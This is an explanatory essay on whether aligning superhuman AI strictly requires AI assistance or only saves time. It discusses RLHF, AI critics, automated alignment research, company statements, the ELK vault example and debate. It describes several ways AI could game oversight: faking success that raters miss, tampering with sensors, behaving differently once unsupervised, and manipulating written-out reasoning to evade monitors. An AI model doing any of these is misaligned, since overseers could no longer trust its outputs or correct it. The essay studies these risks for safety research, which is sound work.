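# Does aligning superhuman AI require help from AI, or does that help only save time?

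## What would it mean for AI help to be required?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment concerns a system's aims, so a well-aligned system can still make mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a system that designs a new compound without knowing it has destructive properties. Any resulting harm would be an accident, but if the system had known about those properties and gone ahead anyway, it would have been misaligned.

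An AI system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at it. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. OpenAI describes it more loosely as "AI vastly smarter than humans".

OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to use AI to help align superhuman AI. One reason, given in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), is that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. The opposing view is that AI help only speeds up work that people could eventually do alone. How much the two sides disagree depends on what kind of help they mean and how strictly they use the word "required".

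### How human ratings train a model

The worry about supervision starts from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then ask people to pick the answer they prefer from several, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

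The Bradley–Terry model, a common form of reward model, gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores a and b, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The formula doesn't account for whether the preferred answer is correct. If raters tend to prefer a wrong answer that reads well, the reward model will score it higher, and the last step will train the language model to produce more answers like it.

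OpenAI ran into a physical version of this problem in 2017. A robot meant to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Language models have no such simple fix. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) calls RLHF "fundamentally limited" by people's capacity to evaluate a model's output.

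RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which work where a program can mark an answer right or wrong, as with a maths problem that has a known solution. Human judgement matters most where a program can't do this. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from early 2026, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment effort and later moved to Anthropic, described the field as still working "on easy mode", since people could read and understand most of what the models did. Nobody knows how quickly alignment will get harder from there. The Google DeepMind paper allows for futures in which methods like RLHF largely suffice and for others in which nobody can effectively oversee a superhuman system.

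### Two jobs for AI

AI could help with judging, where people use one AI system to evaluate another's output. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example. Someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, points out that an attacker could get around the check by naming another folder "/safedir2", which begins with the same characters. The human rater still decides how good the answer is, but does so knowing about the flaw.

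AI could also do alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People chose the problem, set up a server that scored each idea, and gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments, analysed the results and posted their findings to a shared forum. When left to plan their own work, they designed tests that needed few resources before moving on to more demanding ones.

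A laboratory could use one kind of AI help without the other. It could give its raters AI critics while people do all the research, or it could let AI agents run experiments while only people evaluate the results. The two kinds of help are connected, though, because someone has to judge the research that AI produces. Anthropic suggests that evaluating experiments, more than thinking of them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If so, heavy use of AI for research would add to the work of judging.

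### What counts as AI help

"Unaided" work must still allow ordinary software, since nobody could train a neural network by hand, so the term depends on where ordinary software ends and AI begins. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, draws the line at inference. An AI system derives for itself how to produce its outputs, often by learning from data, while ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or database search, carries out rules that people wrote. The guidelines are not binding, and the distinction is not always neat. For example, a chess program that searches through moves using hand-written rules falls outside the definition, but an early medical expert system that draws conclusions from knowledge supplied by doctors falls inside it.

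For alignment, it is more useful to ask whether relying on the tool raises the same problem again. People wrote a calculator's rules and can inspect them, so nobody needs to wonder about its aims. Much the same is true of a proof checker. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, contains a small program called a kernel that accepts or rejects proofs. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, whether a person or an AI conducts it, because the kernel checks the result. Lean's reference manual notes that the checker can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended.

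A language model that criticises an answer fully counts as AI help, because its behaviour came from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote, and it sometimes reports faults that do not exist. Lean's kernel follows rules that engineers wrote, so when an AI finds a proof and the kernel accepts it, AI has helped with the research but not with the checking. If someone then asks a language model whether the theorem means what they intended, AI has also helped with the judging.

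### Three strengths of "required"

AI help is required in principle if no amount of unaided human time would be enough to align superhuman AI. It is required in practice if unaided people could do the job, but only with more time or labour than anyone could supply. It is required by the deadline if unaided people could do the job in a feasible time, but not before someone builds superhuman AI. "Unaided people" means the best people available, working together. A rater who benefits from a critic does not show that people in general need one, because a security expert might well have spotted the "/safedir" flaw alone.

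An old example from logic separates the two weaker senses. A truth table tests whether a formula is true for every combination of true and false values of its variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) notes that a person working by rote could in principle test any such formula, given enough time, tenacity, paper and pencils, although in practice the method becomes unworkable after a few variables. Suppose a clerk fills in one row a second without stopping. A formula with 30 variables has about a billion rows, which would take one clerk 34 years and a thousand clerks under two weeks. If the thousand clerks must answer by tomorrow, they need a computer to meet the deadline. With 70 variables, everyone alive working at the same rate would need roughly 4,700 years, so a computer is required in practice.

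The strongest sense is harder to define because, by the same body of theory, it may never apply. A person can work through the instructions of any computer program without insight or ingenuity, so in principle someone with enough paper could calculate by hand exactly what a language model would write about a piece of code. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, raises the same objection about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If doing the machine's calculations by hand counts as unaided work, AI help is never required in principle.

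Executing an AI critic's program with a pencil should not count as unaided judging. The person is only running the critic slowly, and at the end they know its verdict but have no better idea whether to believe it. Unaided judging has to mean that people reach a verdict through their own understanding, using tools they can trust on other grounds. The claim that AI help is required then means that some of what a superhuman system produces is beyond any human mind to assess, however long the person spends on it. That claim could be true or false.

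Other writers draw the line elsewhere, so it is risky to take a bare "humans cannot check this" at face value. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, discuss computer simulations whose steps people cannot follow. They call a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to access and survey all the steps that justify its result, and they count limited time as part of human nature. Much of what they call essential opacity is therefore opacity in practice in the sense above. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses both terms. It describes a model as opaque in practice because of its number of weights and connections, and often opaque in principle as well because such models form their own patterns from data.

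AI help could also be required in a different sense, if there are too few people to finish the work by a deadline. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, and Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that it can "keep pace" as AI begins to build its successors. Neither reason implies that people could not do the work given more time. The deadline depends on how fast companies choose to go and on what governments allow, so slowing down could remove this requirement without affecting the other two.

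AI help does not guarantee success, even if it is strictly required. OpenAI concedes that some tasks may be too complex for an expert to evaluate correctly, even with a model's help. For such tasks, AI help might be necessary but insufficient, or it might be useless.

### "It only speeds things up"

Someone who thinks AI help only saves time denies that it is required in principle, because they think people would eventually align superhuman AI without it. They can still accept that the help is required to meet a deadline, since people working without it might not finish in time.

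Whether the help is required in practice depends on how large the speed-up is. Cutting twenty years' work to two is a convenience if there is no deadline. Cutting 4,700 years' work to a week is also a speed-up, but it determines whether the work happens at all. People who say AI would "only" save time usually have the first sort of case in mind, and they need to argue that alignment is like that. In a long essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats AI as only saving time when it is merely more efficient than top human researchers. He would consider AI that was better at the research, and not just quicker, a more fundamental advantage.

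Leike reports an informal poll that gives a rough measure of how much AI help was worth in late 2025. Alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If managers can compare the tools to staff in this way, the tools are mostly doing work that people could have done, which looks like a modest speed-up. The tools have improved a good deal since then, though, and the poll has little bearing on whether people can judge a superhuman system's work.

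### Checking every output, or building something trustworthy once

People could try to supervise everything a superhuman system produces, or they could work out once how to build a system that deserves trust and then leave most of its output unread. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. For example, to decide whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can examine the book or consider what you know about the professors who wrote it.

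Deep Blue's programmers approved its design without approving each of its moves. According to Vinge's Principle, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves without a machine could play at least as well by making those moves, which its programmers could not do. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that they still had good reason to believe the machine was trying to win, because they understood how it searched through possible games. Durán and Formanek defend a similar kind of trust in simulations, based on testing, robustness checks, a track record and expert knowledge instead of a review of every step.

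Checking an AI's outputs takes more work with every output, and Anthropic imagines models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse. Volume alone could make AI help required in practice. Finding a way to build a trustworthy system may be extremely hard, but researchers wouldn't have to repeat that work for each line of code, and might manage it without AI help given enough decades. Carlsmith calls that route the "humans-only path", and contrasts it with first building an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. People could also have a reliable way to check outputs before they know how to build a trustworthy system. Mathematicians, for example, could use Lean to check every proof an AI gives them and still have no idea how to build an AI they could trust with anything else.

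The chess example is only a limited guide to language models. Deep Blue's programmers designed its search themselves, and a chess game ends with a clear result. The developers of a language model instead design a training procedure, which in RLHF relies on people's ratings of the model's outputs. Building a trustworthy system with RLHF therefore already involves supervising at least a sample of what it does. If people cannot rate that sample well, the difficulty of checking outputs also makes it difficult to build the system. An alignment method that did not depend on such ratings would avoid this problem.

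Judging and research could each require AI help in any of the three senses, or in none, and the answer for one does not determine the answer for the other.

| | Required in principle? | Required in practice? | Required by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help with judging | | | |
| AI help with research | | | |

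## What have OpenAI and Anthropic claimed, and on what argument?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest claims about needing AI help concern judging AI's work. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, calling AI help the only way to supply the supervision that training needs. Both companies have mostly said that AI would do alignment research faster or in time, which leaves open whether people could do it without AI.

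### OpenAI's plan to hand over the research

OpenAI's superalignment program grew out of an idea that Leike published in 2022, while he was still at the company. He wrote that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment might or might not be among them. He proposed that, instead of relying on finding one, researchers build a minimal viable product for alignment, an AI system that could speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

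Leike didn't claim that automating the research was the only route. He thought it shouldn't matter whether a solution came from people or from automation, and most of his reasons for automating were about labour. The field was short of people, and automation would let a company turn computing power into research. A machine could also propose a million ideas and leave people to pick the best.

Leike accepted that picking the best idea requires someone who can recognise it, but pointed out that relying only on humans has the same weakness. If people can't tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt a good proposal from a human colleague. AI proposals carry an added risk, though, because a system trained on reviewers' approval may have learned to produce the kind of mistake that reviewers miss, rather than just making honest mistakes as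 a colleague might.

By August 2022, judging models' work and doing alignment research had become separate parts of OpenAI's strategy. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu planned to train AI systems for both. They wrote that people were still "pretty good" at evaluating what models did, but that finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper would be much harder. Models might also learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. They thus expected unaided judging to get worse, but they didn't establish whether more time would fix the problem, as it might for a codebase that was merely long.

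The three wanted a system that could make "faster and better" progress on alignment research than humans can. "Better" claims more than a speed-up, since a researcher with better ideas may find in a year what would take others a century, but it doesn't imply that the others would never find it. OpenAI considered it very difficult to find an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and called automation more pragmatic. The plan also relied on the belief that alignment research is substantially easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with AI help.

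OpenAI acknowledged that the plan might fail even if AI help turned out to be necessary. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned. Researchers would then get little help from AI when they needed it.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to carry out the plan. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, were to lead it, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI also claimed more firmly than before that people "won't be able to reliably supervise" systems much smarter than themselves.

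Even so, OpenAI did not claim that only AI could fill the gap. It wrote that developers "can" use AI to assist evaluation, and it listed a second approach, studying how a model trained on tasks that people can judge behaves on tasks that they can't. In December 2023 OpenAI reported a small-scale test of this approach. A model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, which then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. If people could supervise superhuman AI in a similar way, they might not need an AI judge for every hard task.

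A footnote to the July announcement lists two other assumptions that could fail: that a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to use, and that a model can't detect and undermine supervision during training. A perfect rater would not remove either risk, because a model could deserve high ratings throughout training and still behave differently afterwards. AI help with judging therefore addresses only part of the problem OpenAI described.

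The announcement didn't explain why people couldn't do the research themselves. Leike gave some reasons that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He hoped to hand over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research to AI. If AI did 99% of the work in almost no time, people working only on the remaining 1% could get through up to a hundred times as much research. He said the alternative, hiring more people, "doesn't scale that well".

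He also thought it reasonably likely that AI progress would speed up suddenly. Keeping up would then take automated researchers that did thousands of years' worth of work every week, and there was "just no way" that humans could do that. His claim that the deadline makes AI help with research necessary therefore depends on the speed-up happening. Leike made this clear when he said that if AI was still too weak to help after four years, the problem would be less urgent and people would have more time to solve it.

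### Anthropic's "only way"

Anthropic had used stronger language a few months earlier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that "the only way to provide the necessary supervision" would be for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or to help people supervise them. The passage is about scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise work they could not judge well alone. It concerns the feedback developers use to train a model and does not address who should do alignment research.

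Anthropic gave several reasons why human feedback might fall short. People might not know enough to give accurate feedback across a wide range of situations. The AI might fool them, for example into rewarding misleading advice. Or they might be able to give correct feedback with enough effort, but not enough of it for training. In this last case the obstacle is labour, so AI help is required in practice. The other cases could make AI help necessary in principle, but only if people would remain ignorant or fooled however long they studied the output, and Anthropic did not argue that they would.

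The company offered an analogy from chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has great difficulty spotting a grandmaster's. This makes it plausible that judging gets harder as the gap in ability widens. It is weaker support for the claim that AI help is strictly necessary, because a novice can study for years or spend a week analyzing one position with other players. The analogy doesn't show whether the best human experts could close the gap to a superhuman system in the same way.

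"The only way" also covers more than it seems to, because Anthropic's examples of AI-assisted supervision included RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises answers using written principles. RLHF qualifies because its reward model scores far more answers than people could, but this applies human judgement to more answers without necessarily improving it. If a reward model counts as AI help, the claim that training needs AI help is fairly modest, and most developers had already accepted it by 2023. The disputed claim is that people need AI to see faults they would otherwise miss.

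Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic was hopeful about methods that are hard to reconcile with AI help being the "only way". One was process-oriented learning, in which developers reward a model for following steps that human experts understand, not for the final result. The company thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities". It also said that it might be impossible to control a system much more capable than people, in which case AI help would not be enough and nobody should build such systems.

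In December 2023, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, repeated the sentence almost word for word to the US Senate in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), again in a passage on scalable oversight. His "only way" refers to giving models the feedback they need in training. He argues briefly that people "may not be able to" provide good enough feedback, for a number of reasons, and "that is why" AI must help. That premise supports only the weaker conclusion that AI help may be needed, and only if nothing else would improve the feedback.

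Kaplan came closer to a claim about research in a footnote, where he called work with frontier models "an essential ingredient" in developing new safety methods. The footnote is attached to a sentence about using one generation of models as a tool for making the next one safe, so he may partly have meant AI assistance. But his main reason was that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers must have such systems to examine. That argument treats the models as subjects of study, like a biologist's mice, rather than as assistants in the research.

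### How training can reward convincing work

Both companies' claims about judging rest on the argument that training follows the raters' scores, and that on some tasks raters can't tell good work from work that is merely convincing. On those tasks, training rewards convincing work whether or not it is good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Leike called it a "fundamental assumption" that humans can evaluate what a system is doing, and said he expected this to stop being true.

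If good work and merely convincing work get the same score, training favours the convincing kind only when it is easier to produce. Suppose a model can either attempt a task honestly, succeeding 60% of the time, or fake a success. Its raters approve every real success and reject every open failure, but they catch only 20% of the fakes. Honest attempts are then approved 60% of the time and fakes 80% of the time, so training pushes the model towards faking. The raters would have to catch more than 40% of the fakes to reverse this, or more than 90% on a harder task where honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

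Raters therefore need to improve as the tasks get harder, though they don't need to be perfect. An AI critic might help a rater catch more fakes, but so might better instruments, or having a week instead of an hour. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if we also assume that no improvement without AI would be enough.

A thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why more time might not be enough. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate well. Some sequences are far too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge the plan by the video alone.

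One plan might stop the thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. The videos look the same, so the raters give both plans the same rating. Giving them a year to watch the footage wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the evidence they need. Anyone who could walk into the vault and test the stone would know whether the real diamond was still there, without needing a mind as powerful as the system's.

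The obvious remedy is to add sensors, such as cameras that watch one another. Extra visual cues solved the similar problem with OpenAI's robot hand. Christiano and colleagues approve of extra sensors but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a follow-up from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, considers asking an AI to help design sensors or experiments that would expose tampering, but offers counterexamples to approaches that rely on such help too.

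The system's own predictions are another source of evidence. To predict what a doctored camera will show, the system must in some sense represent that someone has doctored it. People could therefore train an added component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope it stayed accurate on complicated ones.

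But two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the system's internal picture into human terms. If the system represents what is at every position in space, this reporter looks up the diamond's position and works out whether it is inside the vault. The other predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the simple cases the person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either. They give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the second reporter scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

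Christiano and colleagues present this as a counterexample because they want training methods that work even in the worst case, and this one could fail. They don't know which reporter training would produce, and in 2021 they saw many promising approaches that nobody had properly explored. The vault example therefore shows that the supervision argument describes a possible failure, which more patient or intelligent raters wouldn't fix. Whether fixing it requires AI depends on whether people can learn the facts in some way that the system can't interfere with.

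### How people judge experts they can't match

People already judge the work of others who are far more skilled than they are. Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that fans can tell which athlete is playing well without being able to play as well themselves, and that shoppers can choose between smartphones they couldn't build. A patient can't check a surgeon's reasoning, but can ask how earlier patients fared or get a second opinion. If these methods work for surgeons, they might also work for superhuman AI.

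These methods work partly because surgeons did not learn their trade by seeking one patient's approval millions of times. Training an AI on human ratings is similar to that. It tries out huge numbers of answers and keeps whatever the raters like, so it tends to find the gaps in their judgement even if no one intends it to. The methods work much less well for human experts who, like fortune-tellers, depend mainly on the approval of people who can't check them.

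Results are the most reliable evidence for a judge who knows less than the expert. A weak chess player can see who won, and training a system to please that player won't turn a lost position into a checkmate. But the result has to reach the judge through a channel the expert doesn't control. In the vault example, it came through a camera that the expert could tamper with. The result also has to arrive before the judge must decide whether to trust the system. One thing people want to know about a superhuman system is how it will behave once it could do serious harm without anyone stopping it, and they can't safely wait to find out.

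A track record is much weaker evidence after this kind of training. A long record is good evidence about people because few could keep up a pretence for thirty years, and they would rarely have a reason to. Both of the vault's reporters would have flawless records on every question people could check, so the record would show that the reporter was competent but not which of the two it was. A record is still some evidence if the truth came out later and the raters played no part in establishing it. But a system that can detect when it is being checked could build up a good record and then act differently, which is the risk in OpenAI's footnote.

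Rival experts can still help despite such training if they are independent and have something to gain from exposing a mistake, as when a second surgeon sees what the patient misses. But when the first expert is superhuman, a human rival may miss the same things as everyone else, so a rival that can keep up will have to be another AI. The appeal to rival experts then becomes an argument for using AI to help with judging. The AI rivals may also have learned to write criticism that only sounds good. When the host of AXRP raised this worry in 2023, Leike called it valid and said it was one of the main things scalable oversight research had to work out.

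The comparison with human experts therefore weakens the claim that AI help is always required. People can often judge superhuman work without AI help when the results are visible, come quickly and are hard to fake. Ordinary methods of checking work give much less protection when its quality shows only in reports that the system can influence, or only when it's too late.

### After the superalignment team

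OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had left. According to the explainer *What is superalignment?*, the team had planned to hand more and more alignment research to AI while keeping people "in the loop". Versions of that plan are now central at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated the argument in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that supervising systems whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem. His team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria for success and had made little progress. But he argued that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they have reason to trust with it, rather than work on superintelligence directly. If humans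 can figure out how to align superintelligence, he wrote, a human-level automated researcher can too.

That sentence is a conditional claim that if people can solve the problem, an automated researcher could solve it too. This makes AI help with research a second way to solve the problem, not a requirement. Someone who thinks AI help is required in principle would deny that people can solve it alone, and the claim doesn't cover whether a human-level AI could solve it if people can't. Leike's reason for using an automated researcher is time. He warned that AI capabilities might soon improve much faster, leaving little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

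The conditional is plausible but not certain. "Humans" here means a whole research community, whose members correct one another because they make different mistakes. A reader objects in a comment under the essay that many copies of one model may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to catch it. If so, the copies together would not match a human field, even if each had human-level skill.

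Leike was more relaxed about judging the automated researcher itself. He expected people to understand its work, since alignment research is their own field. In 2023 he had told AXRP that nobody could look at everything produced by the equivalent of millions of researchers. The two statements are compatible if people can understand any one piece of the work but can't read all of it. In that case, they would need AI help with judging at this stage only because there is too much to read. The harder problem comes later, when the automated researcher helps build systems that think in ways people can't follow.

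By September 2026, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hoped it would be useful for alignment, writing that such a system "could help us solve alignment". It also conceded that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

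On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist made a stronger claim in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that there is no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from their training to new situations, and that people seem unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". Of OpenAI's statements, this comes closest to saying that alignment research needs AI. But "soon" limits the claim to the near term, and he gave no argument that people would fail if they had longer.

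Pachocki said that during training, an AI usually evaluates whether a model's actions fit its developers' written principles. OpenAI has mainly checked the outcome by monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He reported that the company can rely on this less and less, because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress increasingly often.

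Anthropic's recent statements about research also appeal to speed. For example, its announcement *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) expresses a wish to keep pace. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who ran the experiments behind it, were more cautious in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They wrote that automation "may accelerate progress" and named human researchers' time as the bottleneck. They chose problems where they could use a benchmark, rather than a person's opinion, to judge whether a fix had worked.

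Anthropic now puts more weight than it did in 2023 on the volume of work to be judged. In *When AI builds itself*, the company warned that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude already checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for defects before the change goes in. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that organisations, and eventually societies, will need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches what people intended. He did not say that the tools had to be AI.

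Both companies have also begun to discuss slowing down. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models start to build their successors. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, rather than any need for the models' help with alignment. A slowdown would give human researchers more time, which both companies say is short. It would help them less with judging work that they can't assess now, unless they used the extra time to find ways of checking it.

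## How much can a limited judge check alone, and how much with AI help?

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Theorists model the human judge as a simple, reliable procedure with limited time, then work out what it can settle alone and what it can settle with help from far more capable systems. In this model, the judge may depend heavily on this help, but only because its time is limited.

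A "limited" judge here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as the square or the cube. If the number of steps is the cube of the size, a question of size 50 takes 125,000 steps, or about a day and a half at one step a second. If the number of steps instead doubles with each extra unit of size, as with the truth tables described earlier, the same question takes about 36 million years at the same speed.

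### Solving, checking and refereeing

P is the class of problems that a judge can solve alone in polynomial time. Examples include sorting a list of names and finding the shortest route between two towns on a map.

A judge can settle more problems if a stronger system supplies an argument to check. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try. But if an AI system produces a list of 300 names, the judge only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The judge doesn't need to trust the system or know how it found the list. NP is the class of problems for which a judge can check a "yes" answer this way in polynomial time.

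The judge is worse off if the system reports that no such group exists, because then there is no list to check. Many claims about advanced AI have this form, such as that a program has no security holes or that a plan has no harmful side effects. The judge can get help from a second system that is just as capable and is rewarded for finding a group. If that system fails to find one, its failure is evidence that none exists.

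In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this idea. Two AI systems take turns making short statements to a human judge, and training rewards the system the judge picks. For example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second system replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind.

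The paper's main theorem is that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class contains everything in P and NP, as well as problems that seem much harder, such as whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of moves is limited.

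A judge who can put a series of unpredictable questions to a single untrusted system, instead of reading one fixed argument, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as with debate. Fortnow refers to this result, known as IP = PSPACE, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). But the known method turns the question into algebra, which suits a computer better than a person judging an argument in English.

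### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose two systems run the same computation of 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. They start from the same state, meaning the contents of the computer's memory, but report different final states. A judge working alone would have to redo every step, which would take about 12 days at one step a second.

With the systems' help, the judge can ask each one for the state at the midpoint, step 524,288. If the answers differ, the systems diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged in the second. Suppose one system is right and the other first goes wrong at step 700,000. They agree at step 524,288, disagree at step 786,432 and agree at step 655,360, so the error lies between steps 655,360 and 786,432. Each round halves the range, and after 20 rounds only one step is left. The systems agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so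 the judge carries out the step and sees which system is right.

| Steps in the computation | Judge alone, at one step a second | Judge with two opposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 12 days | 20 rounds and one step |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 34 years | 30 rounds and one step |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | nearly 35,000 years | 40 rounds and one step |

Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting prime numbers. One system states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opposing system picks a half whose count is wrong. They keep dividing until they reach a single number. The judge only has to check that the claimed counts add up at each step and test whether the last number is prime.

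The method assumes that one of the systems is honest and able to do the computation. If both give the same wrong answer, the judge has no dispute to investigate. If they give different wrong answers, one can still win, because the final check only shows which system is right about that step.

Irving and colleagues hope that training will make honesty the winning strategy for debaters because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say only experiments can establish whether this is true in a given setting. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies its opponent can't refute. Training a system against a copy of itself keeps the two sides matched, but the copies may share blind spots.

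In a small test in the paper, an image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and each revealed three pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The honest debater usually won, but the liar still won about one game in nine, even though its opponent knew the answer.

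### Why the theorem holds

The main idea of the proof is also to halve a computation. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so any computation that finishes does so within 2^m steps. About m rounds of halving will therefore isolate a single step. For a problem in PSPACE, m is polynomial in the size of the question, so the judge has time for the whole debate even when the computation would take exponentially long.

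Irving and colleagues state the result more generally, using a textbook theorem that turns every PSPACE problem into a game. A proposer and a challenger take turns, and after a polynomial number of moves the judge applies a fixed rule to decide who won. The answer to the problem is "yes" exactly when the proposer can win whatever the challenger does, so if both sides play perfectly, the judge can learn the answer from who wins a single game. The judge doesn't have to understand the moves, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go by checking that the players followed the rules and counting the score.

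A judge with unlimited time could find the answer without debaters by working through every possible game, one at a time, reusing the same paper and noting only which positions were wins. This takes a modest amount of paper but usually an exponential amount of time. Debate therefore lets a judge with little time reach answers that the judge could reach alone given enough time.

### Required in practice but not in principle

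In this model, judging never requires AI help in principle. The patient judge's search counts as unaided work, unlike carrying out an AI critic's program by hand, because people wrote the search procedure and understand why it gives the right answer.

But if the unaided search takes exponential time, AI help is required in practice for all but small problems. Hiring more people or delaying superhuman AI by a decade or a century wouldn't help much, because doubling the workforce or the time only lets people solve problems one unit larger.

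Debate can also save a judge a lot of reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many times a judge has to query the record of a debate. For any problem that debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so making a question a thousand times longer adds a roughly fixed number of queries.
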